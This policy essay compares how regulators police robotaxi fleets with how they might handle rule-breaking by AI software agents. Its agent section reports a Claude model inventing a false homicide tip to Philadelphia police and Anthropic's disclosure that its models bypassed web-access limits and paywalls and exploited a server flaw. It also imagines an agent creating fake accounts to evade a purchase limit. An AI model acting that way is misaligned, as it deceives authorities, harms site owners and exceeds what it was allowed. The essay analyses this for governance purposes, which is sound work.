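In October 2025 Tesla added a speed profile called "Mad Max" to Full Self-Driving. Tesla promised "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing "Hurry" profile, according to the release note quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. Some drivers reported that their cars could exceed the speed limit. NHTSA asked Tesla for information but said that the person behind the wheel was "fully responsible" for obeying traffic law, according to Claims Journal (2025). The agency had opened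 an investigation that month into 2.9 million Teslas after dozens of reports of traffic violations and crashes.

A speeding ticket may still deter the drivers of these cars, because they can choose a slower profile. It deters the company less, since the company could sell an attractive feature while its customers pay the fines. The company did not promise in the release note that the cars would break speed limits, so the note is weaker evidence of a deliberate violation than the rolling-stop filing.

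A robotaxi has no driver to blame for a violation. Tesla started its service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). Videos from the launch showed some of the cars speeding. In September 2026 NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened the agency's review, estimates that 1,000 vehicles could be affected. It lists four incident reports, three of which are social media videos, and no crashes.

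That is too little evidence to show a pattern. Lambert (2026) calculates in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that the 120-day limit gives NHTSA until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. If the agency investigates, the cars' logs should help explain any speeding. A car that did not recognise that the lower limit applied would need better maps or sign reading. If it recognised the limit and exceeded it by a fixed margin, someone at Tesla would have chosen that margin.

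### Rules that sensible drivers bend

Some deliberate violations are defensible. Waymo's cars cross a double yellow line to pass a stopped delivery truck because waiting would hold up the traffic behind them, and most human drivers would do the same if the way were clear.

The company gains business from this. Jennifer Jeffries, a regular passenger, told Bindley that she used to avoid taking Waymos downtown after one waited several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She now uses them there. So g includes the business from customers like Jeffries as well as the minutes saved, though other drivers also benefit when a robotaxi gets out of their way.

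When a car must either cross a line or wait and block a lane, a city that punishes only one of these pushes the fleet towards the other. Heavy fines for crossing the line and none for blocking a lane would encourage companies to make their cars wait. The March 2026 version of California's SB 1246 could have had the opposite effect. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), a company would have owed $1,000 if a robotaxi that could still drive obstructed a road for more than five minutes, and $5,000 if any robotaxi did so for more than 30 minutes. With no fine for crossing a line, the company would have had a strong financial reason to make its cars cross, perhaps even when waiting was safer.

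A company could write an exception to a rule into its code, as Tesla did. This is quick, and engineers can define the conditions very precisely. However, the public may not know about the exception, and a company that profits from faster trips has an interest in making the conditions generous.

A legislature could write the exception into law instead. It might let any vehicle cross a double line at low speed to pass a stationary obstruction if the driver or driving system can see that the oncoming lane is clear for the whole manoeuvre. Human drivers and robotaxis would follow the same rule, and an officer could check most of it from the roadside. But legislatures work slowly and cannot foresee every obstruction.

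A regulator could approve exceptions one at a time, as the Texas Public Safety Commission already can for automated vehicles. This seems the best option for a manoeuvre that a fleet performs every day, as long as the regulator publishes the conditions and the company reports how often its cars use the exception and what happens. In rarer cases, a company could break the rule and defend the decision afterwards, but it would need a way to do so, which California's notice of noncompliance does not provide.

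The case for an exception is strongest when obeying the rule would harm other people, as waiting behind the truck would. A complete stop at an empty junction takes a few seconds and blocks nobody, so Tesla's rolling stop was harder to justify than Waymo's line crossing.

### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine could even make a violation more common. The best-known evidence is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, between January and June 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., but some parents came late and a teacher had to stay with their children.

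For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then, at six randomly chosen centres, they introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The other four centres were the comparison group. At the start of week 17 the six centres dropped the fine without explaining why.

| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, with the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
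|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals roughly doubled where parents faced a fine and did not fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini give two possible explanations and say their data cannot rule out either. Parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Or parents may not have known what would happen if they were late too often, and inferred from the fine that nothing worse was coming.

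A follow-up, *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), used the same fine at six of ten other centres and recorded each family separately. Late arrivals rose again, and rose further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before.

In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the day-care situation to people recruited online and asked how they would behave. In contrast to the field studies, people anticipated less lateness when there was a fine, and the researchers did not find the expected change in moral attitudes. People may not act as they predict in a survey, so this does not overturn the field studies, but it makes it risky to assume that their result applies to every small fine. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

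Ottenheimer makes a similar argument about Waymo, calling a fine that doesn't change behaviour "a permit with a per-diem". San Francisco's figures are consistent with that view but cannot prove it. Parking fines applied to Waymo from the start, so there is no earlier period without fines to compare against, and no comparison group. The number of tickets also rose partly because the fleet grew.

Parking fines cost Waymo only about ten cents a ride, on the rough estimate of one ticket for every 1,200 rides. A company can absorb that or add it to the fare without anyone there feeling less obliged to follow the rules.

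For some violations, it might be acceptable for a fine to act as a price. If a robotaxi drops off a passenger at an empty tour-bus stand at 3 a.m., the city may reasonably prefer to allow it and take the money. It could set the price properly by charging for kerb space, with higher rates at busy times. But no city would want to sell the right to pass a school bus while children are crossing. A fine for that kind of violation has failed if the company is content to pay it.

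### Publicity and permit risk

Ticket prices may matter little to a fleet compared with public records of violations and the risk of losing a permit. Waymo's response to its school bus violations gives this some support. Its safety committee approved an urgent software update 13 days after NHTSA opened an investigation, when the fines in Austin still came to only a few thousand dollars. But Waymo had already found a violation through its own monitoring and might have acted without outside pressure.

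Publicity alone had much less effect on how Waymo's cars parked. San Francisco publishes its parking tickets, and newspapers reported Waymo's 2024 total in March 2025, but the company received about seven times as many tickets in 2025 as in 2024. Illegal parking posed little threat to its state permit, whereas regulators could treat school bus violations as a safety defect. This suggests that formal powers affect a company's behavior more than embarrassment does. But these are only two cases, and managers presumably worry more about hitting a child than about blocking a tour bus, whatever the regulator does.

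The threat of a penalty also cannot make a company find a fault it does not understand. Waymo had strong reasons to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes in the summer of 2026, but the cars entered closed lanes again that autumn.

Gneezy and Rustichini's second explanation is relevant to California's notices of noncompliance. In their model, parents do not know whether the owner of the centre is strict enough to exclude a child or can only charge a fine, so they limit their lateness to avoid finding out. Once the owner charges a fine, they conclude that she will do nothing worse.

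FOX LA's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* explains that the law leaves the DMV to decide what happens to a company that keeps receiving notices. An unknown consequence that might include losing a permit could deter a company more than a known fine of $115, but only while companies believe the DMV might act. In the model, an owner who ignores a long delay reveals that she is not strict, and companies would conclude the same about a DMV that received hundreds of notices and did nothing.

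### Fleet points, rising fines and company logs

A points system for fleets would make it easier to predict when a permit is at risk, but the threshold would be hard to set. California's limit of four points a year for a human driver would be far too strict for a whole fleet, but scaling it in proportion to mileage would be much too lenient. Waymo's cars drive about 133 million miles a year in California, perhaps as many as 10,000 private cars do, so the company could collect about 41,000 points a year before the state acted.

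The March version of SB 1246 would have allowed action against a permit after three violations of the bill's rules. That threshold would also be too low for a large company if it applied to ordinary traffic violations. The hypothetical fleet would reach it in 11 days with 100 detected violations a year, or in about 13 hours if all 2,000 were found in its logs.

A better threshold would be based on how a fleet's violations per million miles compare with those of human drivers on the same streets. Speed cameras and school bus cameras could allow a fair comparison because they detect violations by robotaxis and human drivers in the same way. Police notices would be less reliable because officers may watch robotaxis more closely or decide that writing a notice is not worth the effort.

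A points system would also have to account for a single fault that affects several cars. If seven cars make the same mistake at the same road closure, penalizing each one would overstate the number of faults. The regulator could count the fault once, set a deadline for fixing it, and add heavy points if it came back. The company would be tempted to call each recurrence a new fault, so the regulator would need enough technical data to check.

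Rising fines have a similar problem with scale. In the earlier example, 100 tickets cost one company $580,750 because each cost $115 more than the last. If ten companies with a tenth of the fleet each received ten tickets, they would pay $63,250 in total for the same driving. The total would also fall to $63,250 if one company received ten tickets from each of ten cities that kept separate counts. This matters because cities want their own penalties. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reports that a city supervisor was seeking local fines in July. A statewide count adjusted for mileage would avoid both distortions.

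Requiring companies to disclose violations from their logs would probably help most, because both points and fines depend on how many violations the authorities know about. But the logs would miss some offences. If the software mistakes a tow-away zone for an ordinary parking space, for example, it will record a legal stop. Regulators would therefore need to examine random samples of the raw video and compare them with police reports and camera records. They could publish violation rates and locations without revealing passengers' journeys.

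Disclosure also gives a company a reason to look less hard for its own mistakes. To counter this, the penalty for a violation the company reports should be much lower than for one it conceals. Suppose the fine for a reported violation is $50, and outsiders would catch 5 per cent of unreported ones. The fine for an unreported violation would have to exceed $1,000 for concealment to cost more on average than reporting. The regulator would have to treat violations the company honestly missed more leniently, or the higher fine would punish poor detection as if it were dishonesty.

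These measures could be combined for the hypothetical fleet. The company would report its illegal stops, pay $50 for each, and have 60 days to correct the fault. In that time its cars would make about 330 illegal stops, for roughly $16,500 in fines. After the deadline the fine could rise to $500. If the company did nothing, it would owe about $835,000 over the rest of the year, well above the $500,000 cost of the fix. The higher fine would be ten times the assumed harm, too much to be a fair price for an illegal stop, but by then the regulator would have told the company to end the illegal stops.

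## What carries over to AI agents that act through software

Fines, deadlines and disclosure rules for a robotaxi fleet work only if someone can connect a violation to a company. That connection is harder to make with AI agents, which are programs that use AI models to browse websites, buy things, file forms and run code. They can break minor rules too, for example by bypassing a website's limits or submitting a form they shouldn't have.

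### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) explains that Anthropic, the model's developer, had assigned it to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case." It also claimed to remember seeing someone in the area who matched the description. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model left the name and contact fields blank.

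The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and it had never reached investigators.

That was 81 days after the model sent the tip. Fortune does not report when Anthropic discovered the tip, so it is unclear how much of the delay came before the discovery and how much after. California gives a robotaxi manufacturer 72 hours to pass on a notice of noncompliance, but that period starts when the company receives a police officer's report, and in Philadelphia there was no officer to write one.

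The police also depended on Anthropic to identify the agent. Anyone can read the number plate of an empty Waymo, but nothing on the form showed that software had filled it in. The blank name field would not have looked suspicious, because people with information about a murder often want to stay anonymous.

Responsibility was unusually simple because Anthropic had developed the model, was running it and had set the task. Waymo is in much the same position with its robotaxis.

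Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after contacting the police. It describes four kinds of behaviour: Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on its web access. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and did not name the organisations involved.

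Anthropic described most of these actions as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. The Philadelphia tip does not fit that description well, because the website apparently let Claude submit the form without any trouble. Claude's mistake seems to have been treating a police tip line like any other form. According to Fortune, the company said it was changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. If the training concentrates on persistence, it may not correct this mistake, just as Waymo's first school bus update did not make every car stop.

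Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This resembles Waymo's decision to keep its cars off freeways in May 2026. A restriction like this works immediately, even if nobody understands the fault yet, but the company can lift it at any time.

Rosenberg (2026) reports in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* that police officials met Anthropic's representatives. The news accounts from that week mention no fine or criminal charge.

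*Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) describes another of the incidents, in which an Anthropic test model submitted one visa application through a public State Department form in May and 19 more in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic told the department on 8 October, more than four months after the first application. Catching the May application and finding its cause might have prevented the other 19, although it is not certain that the same fault produced them all.

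### What developers have to report

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) limits the term to four situations:

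- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident;
- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its own developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

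The Philadelphia tip was none of these, because Claude misled the police rather than Anthropic and no one was hurt. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and Haiku models are Anthropic's smallest, so the law may not have applied to this one.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Because it also covers only such incidents, it probably would not apply to a false tip that nobody read. Neither state's law is designed for minor violations.

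The White House may have gone further. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported on 9 October that the administration was requiring AI companies to report incidents and fix the problems they disclose. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, called reporting a national security obligation. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the visa applications prompted the demand, so it apparently covers incidents that did little damage. The task force did not specify any penalty, but a week later it warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

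| | What companies must report | Deadline | Would it cover the Philadelphia tip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | No |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Probably not |
| White House task force, since October 2026 | Security incidents involving a company's models | None reported | Possibly |

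The states' high thresholds make sense because an emergency services office would have little use for a separate report each time an agent ignored a download limit. If a company's agents completed 10 million web tasks a day and broke a rule once in every 100,000, reporting every violation would mean 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year.

But if each violation affected a different website, 36,500 website owners would each see one odd event and have no way of knowing about the others. Quarterly totals for each type of violation would reveal the pattern without much paperwork. California has already chosen this approach for robotaxis that obstruct roads, and the law that takes effect in 2028 requires statistics for each manufacturer. Under SB 53, by contrast, incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the annual summaries, which start in 2027, will be anonymised, so outsiders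 will not be able to compare one company's agents with another's.

### Obedience, intention and control

An employee who drives a delivery van must stop at a red light even if the boss is in a hurry. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers should similarly design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when breaking the law would help the person instructing them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an assessment of the proposal, explains that this idea draws on the law of agency, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. Those rules assume that human agents answer for their own offences, which makes it harder for an employer to profit by having someone else do the harm. An AI agent that carried out every instruction would remove this check.

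Before a car can run without a driver in Arizona, someone must state in writing that it can obey traffic law. A similar advance requirement would be even more useful for software agents, because so many of their violations will go unseen.

One objection is that obeying the law may not be enough. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that existing laws were written for people, and that an act that is harmless when a person does it may cause damage when AI systems do it at great speed or scale. This matters less for minor violations, where the agent has broken a rule that already exists. The more practical difficulty is that an agent designed to obey the law may still break it. Waymo meant its cars to stop for school buses, and Anthropic presumably did not want Claude to invent evidence for the police. Someone still has to detect such failures and make the company correct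 them.

Intention causes a different problem, because giving false information to the police is normally a crime only if the person knows that it is false. It is debatable whether Claude knew anything in the relevant sense, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic meant to send a tip. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that rules like this could shield the use of AI from liability altogether. They propose applying objective standards instead. For example, a court could ask whether a careful company would have let a model submit forms on randomly selected live websites, and it would not have to decide what the model believed.

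Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to say that an AI system acted intentionally. They cite experiments in which agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when the law should treat such conduct as intentional. This could matter for fraud, where intention is central to the offence. The question already arises under California's SB 53, which defines catastrophic risk to include unsupervised AI conduct that would be murder, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Those crimes depend on a state of mind. For minor violations, Ayres and Balkin's approach is better. Parking officers do not ask what a driver intended, and a regulator dealing with thousands of small breaches could not examine the reasoning behind each one.

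Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the incentives, monitoring and punishment employers use to control human agents will work on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret and acts at unprecedented speed and scale. Robotaxis suggest that regulators can manage software they cannot interpret. Officials at California's DMV could not interpret the decisions of Waymo's software, but they could still order the company to keep its driverless cars off the freeways. Speed is harder to deal with, because the DMV took six days to issue that order after the Burlingame incident, and an agent could file many thousands of forms in that time.

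Making the software a legal person would not help much. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but only because they act through human officeholders whom the law can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". An AI agent may have no such officeholder. Tennessee's law has a similar gap, since it treats driving software as a person without naming anyone to pay the ticket.

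### Number plates for software

Several researchers have proposed identifiers for AI systems that would work a little like the number on a delivery robot. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) would give an ID to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, much as one Boeing 747 can be told apart from another. A model may be running in millions of sessions at once, so its name alone would not show which session broke a rule. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that a unique identifier could connect an action to the agent's user, its developer and the company that offers it as a service (the deployer).

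According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), IDs could help people respond to an incident and act against the particular agent causing harm. If Claude's tip had included an ID, the police website could in principle have alerted Anthropic on 18 July, perhaps while the test was still running. The site would have had to read the ID, and a person or program would have had to follow up on a message labelled as spam.

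The same paper warns that thieves could steal IDs and that attackers could use them to target particular agents and their users. A more basic weakness is that an agent can leave out its ID. Unlike a car without a number plate, which is easy to spot, an agent without an ID looks like a human visitor. A website could require all visitors to prove they are human, but on a tip line for murders this would scare off witnesses.

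IDs are more promising where someone controls entry. *AICID* (2026) describes a prototype ID for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each record names the underlying model, its version and a linked human operator. A journal could request the ID when it receives a manuscript. Banks and government offices could ask for the same details before accepting a form, though they would still have trouble catching agents that pretended to be people.

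### Ten concert tickets

The Philadelphia case was simple because one company filled every role. Suppose instead that a user in Brazil asks a shopping agent for ten tickets to a concert in Tokyo. The Japanese ticket site allows two per person, so the agent opens five accounts under invented names. An Irish company runs the agent, using a model from an American developer.

The site's records show five customers. If its operator becomes suspicious, it may be able to trace them only to a rented server. The Irish company should know which customer used the agent and what the agent did, but it may not know why the model invented names. The user might have suggested it, the Irish company might have told the agent to get round purchase limits, or the model might have done it unprompted. The Japanese police would almost certainly not investigate a breach worth a few hundred dollars, because they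 would need records from companies in two other countries and perhaps the user's account from a third.

A robotaxi has a plate and a permit. When it breaks a traffic rule, it does so on a street where people can see it, and the police in that city have authority over it.

The most workable rule would probably be to hold the deployer responsible by default, as Texas does with the holder of a fleet's authorisation. The deployer has the customer's details and can switch the agent off. It could recover the penalty from the developer by contract, or avoid it by showing that the user had asked for the violation, much as the owner of a speeding car in California can show that a customer had rented it. Collecting from a deployer abroad would still be difficult, but a country could require foreign companies to name a local representative before selling agents there.

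This rule fails if there is no deployer. People can download some AI models and run them on their own computers, where no company keeps a log or can stop them. The developer cannot correct those copies either. A model that runs on the developer's own servers is easier to correct than Waymo's cars, because every user can get the new version at once.

### Which vehicle tools survive

| Tool for vehicles | Counterpart for software agents | How well it carries over |
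|---|---|---|
| Number plate | Agent ID | Only where a website or office can refuse agents without one |
| Owner liability | Deployer pays unless it can show that the user was responsible | Well for commercial services, badly for privately run copies |
| Notice of noncompliance | Complaint to the deployer and a regulator | Well, if the victim can tell that an agent was involved |
| Company reports and logs | Regular totals of violations by type | Well, and more necessary because there are fewer witnesses |
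| Recall | Update to the model | Very well on the developer's servers, hardly at all for downloaded copies |
| Permit restriction | Limits on internet access or on certain actions | Only if a law first requires a permit |
| Licence points | None | Not at all |

Company logs matter most because Philadelphia's police would probably never have known about the tip without Anthropic. As with robotaxis, a heavy fine for the tip itself could therefore discourage the company from looking for its own mistakes.

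Fines based on the average harm would have less effect on companies that run software agents than on those that run fleets. Officers look for illegal parking every day, but the chance that an outsider detects a software agent's violation and traces it to a company may be close to zero. If that chance were one in 10,000, a violation that did $5 of harm would need a $50,000 fine, which no court would think fair for inventing five ticket buyers.

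Restricting what agents may do is technically easy, as Anthropic showed when it cut off web access for its tests, but the legal power to do so is missing, since no permit was needed to send Claude to a police website. A legislature could create a permit for agents that deal with government offices, perhaps allowing them to read any page but requiring a person's approval before they submit a form. That would be a small burden for homicide tips and visa applications. Requiring approval for every purchase, however, would defeat much of the purpose of a shopping agent, as San Francisco's 30-foot rule did for delivery robots.
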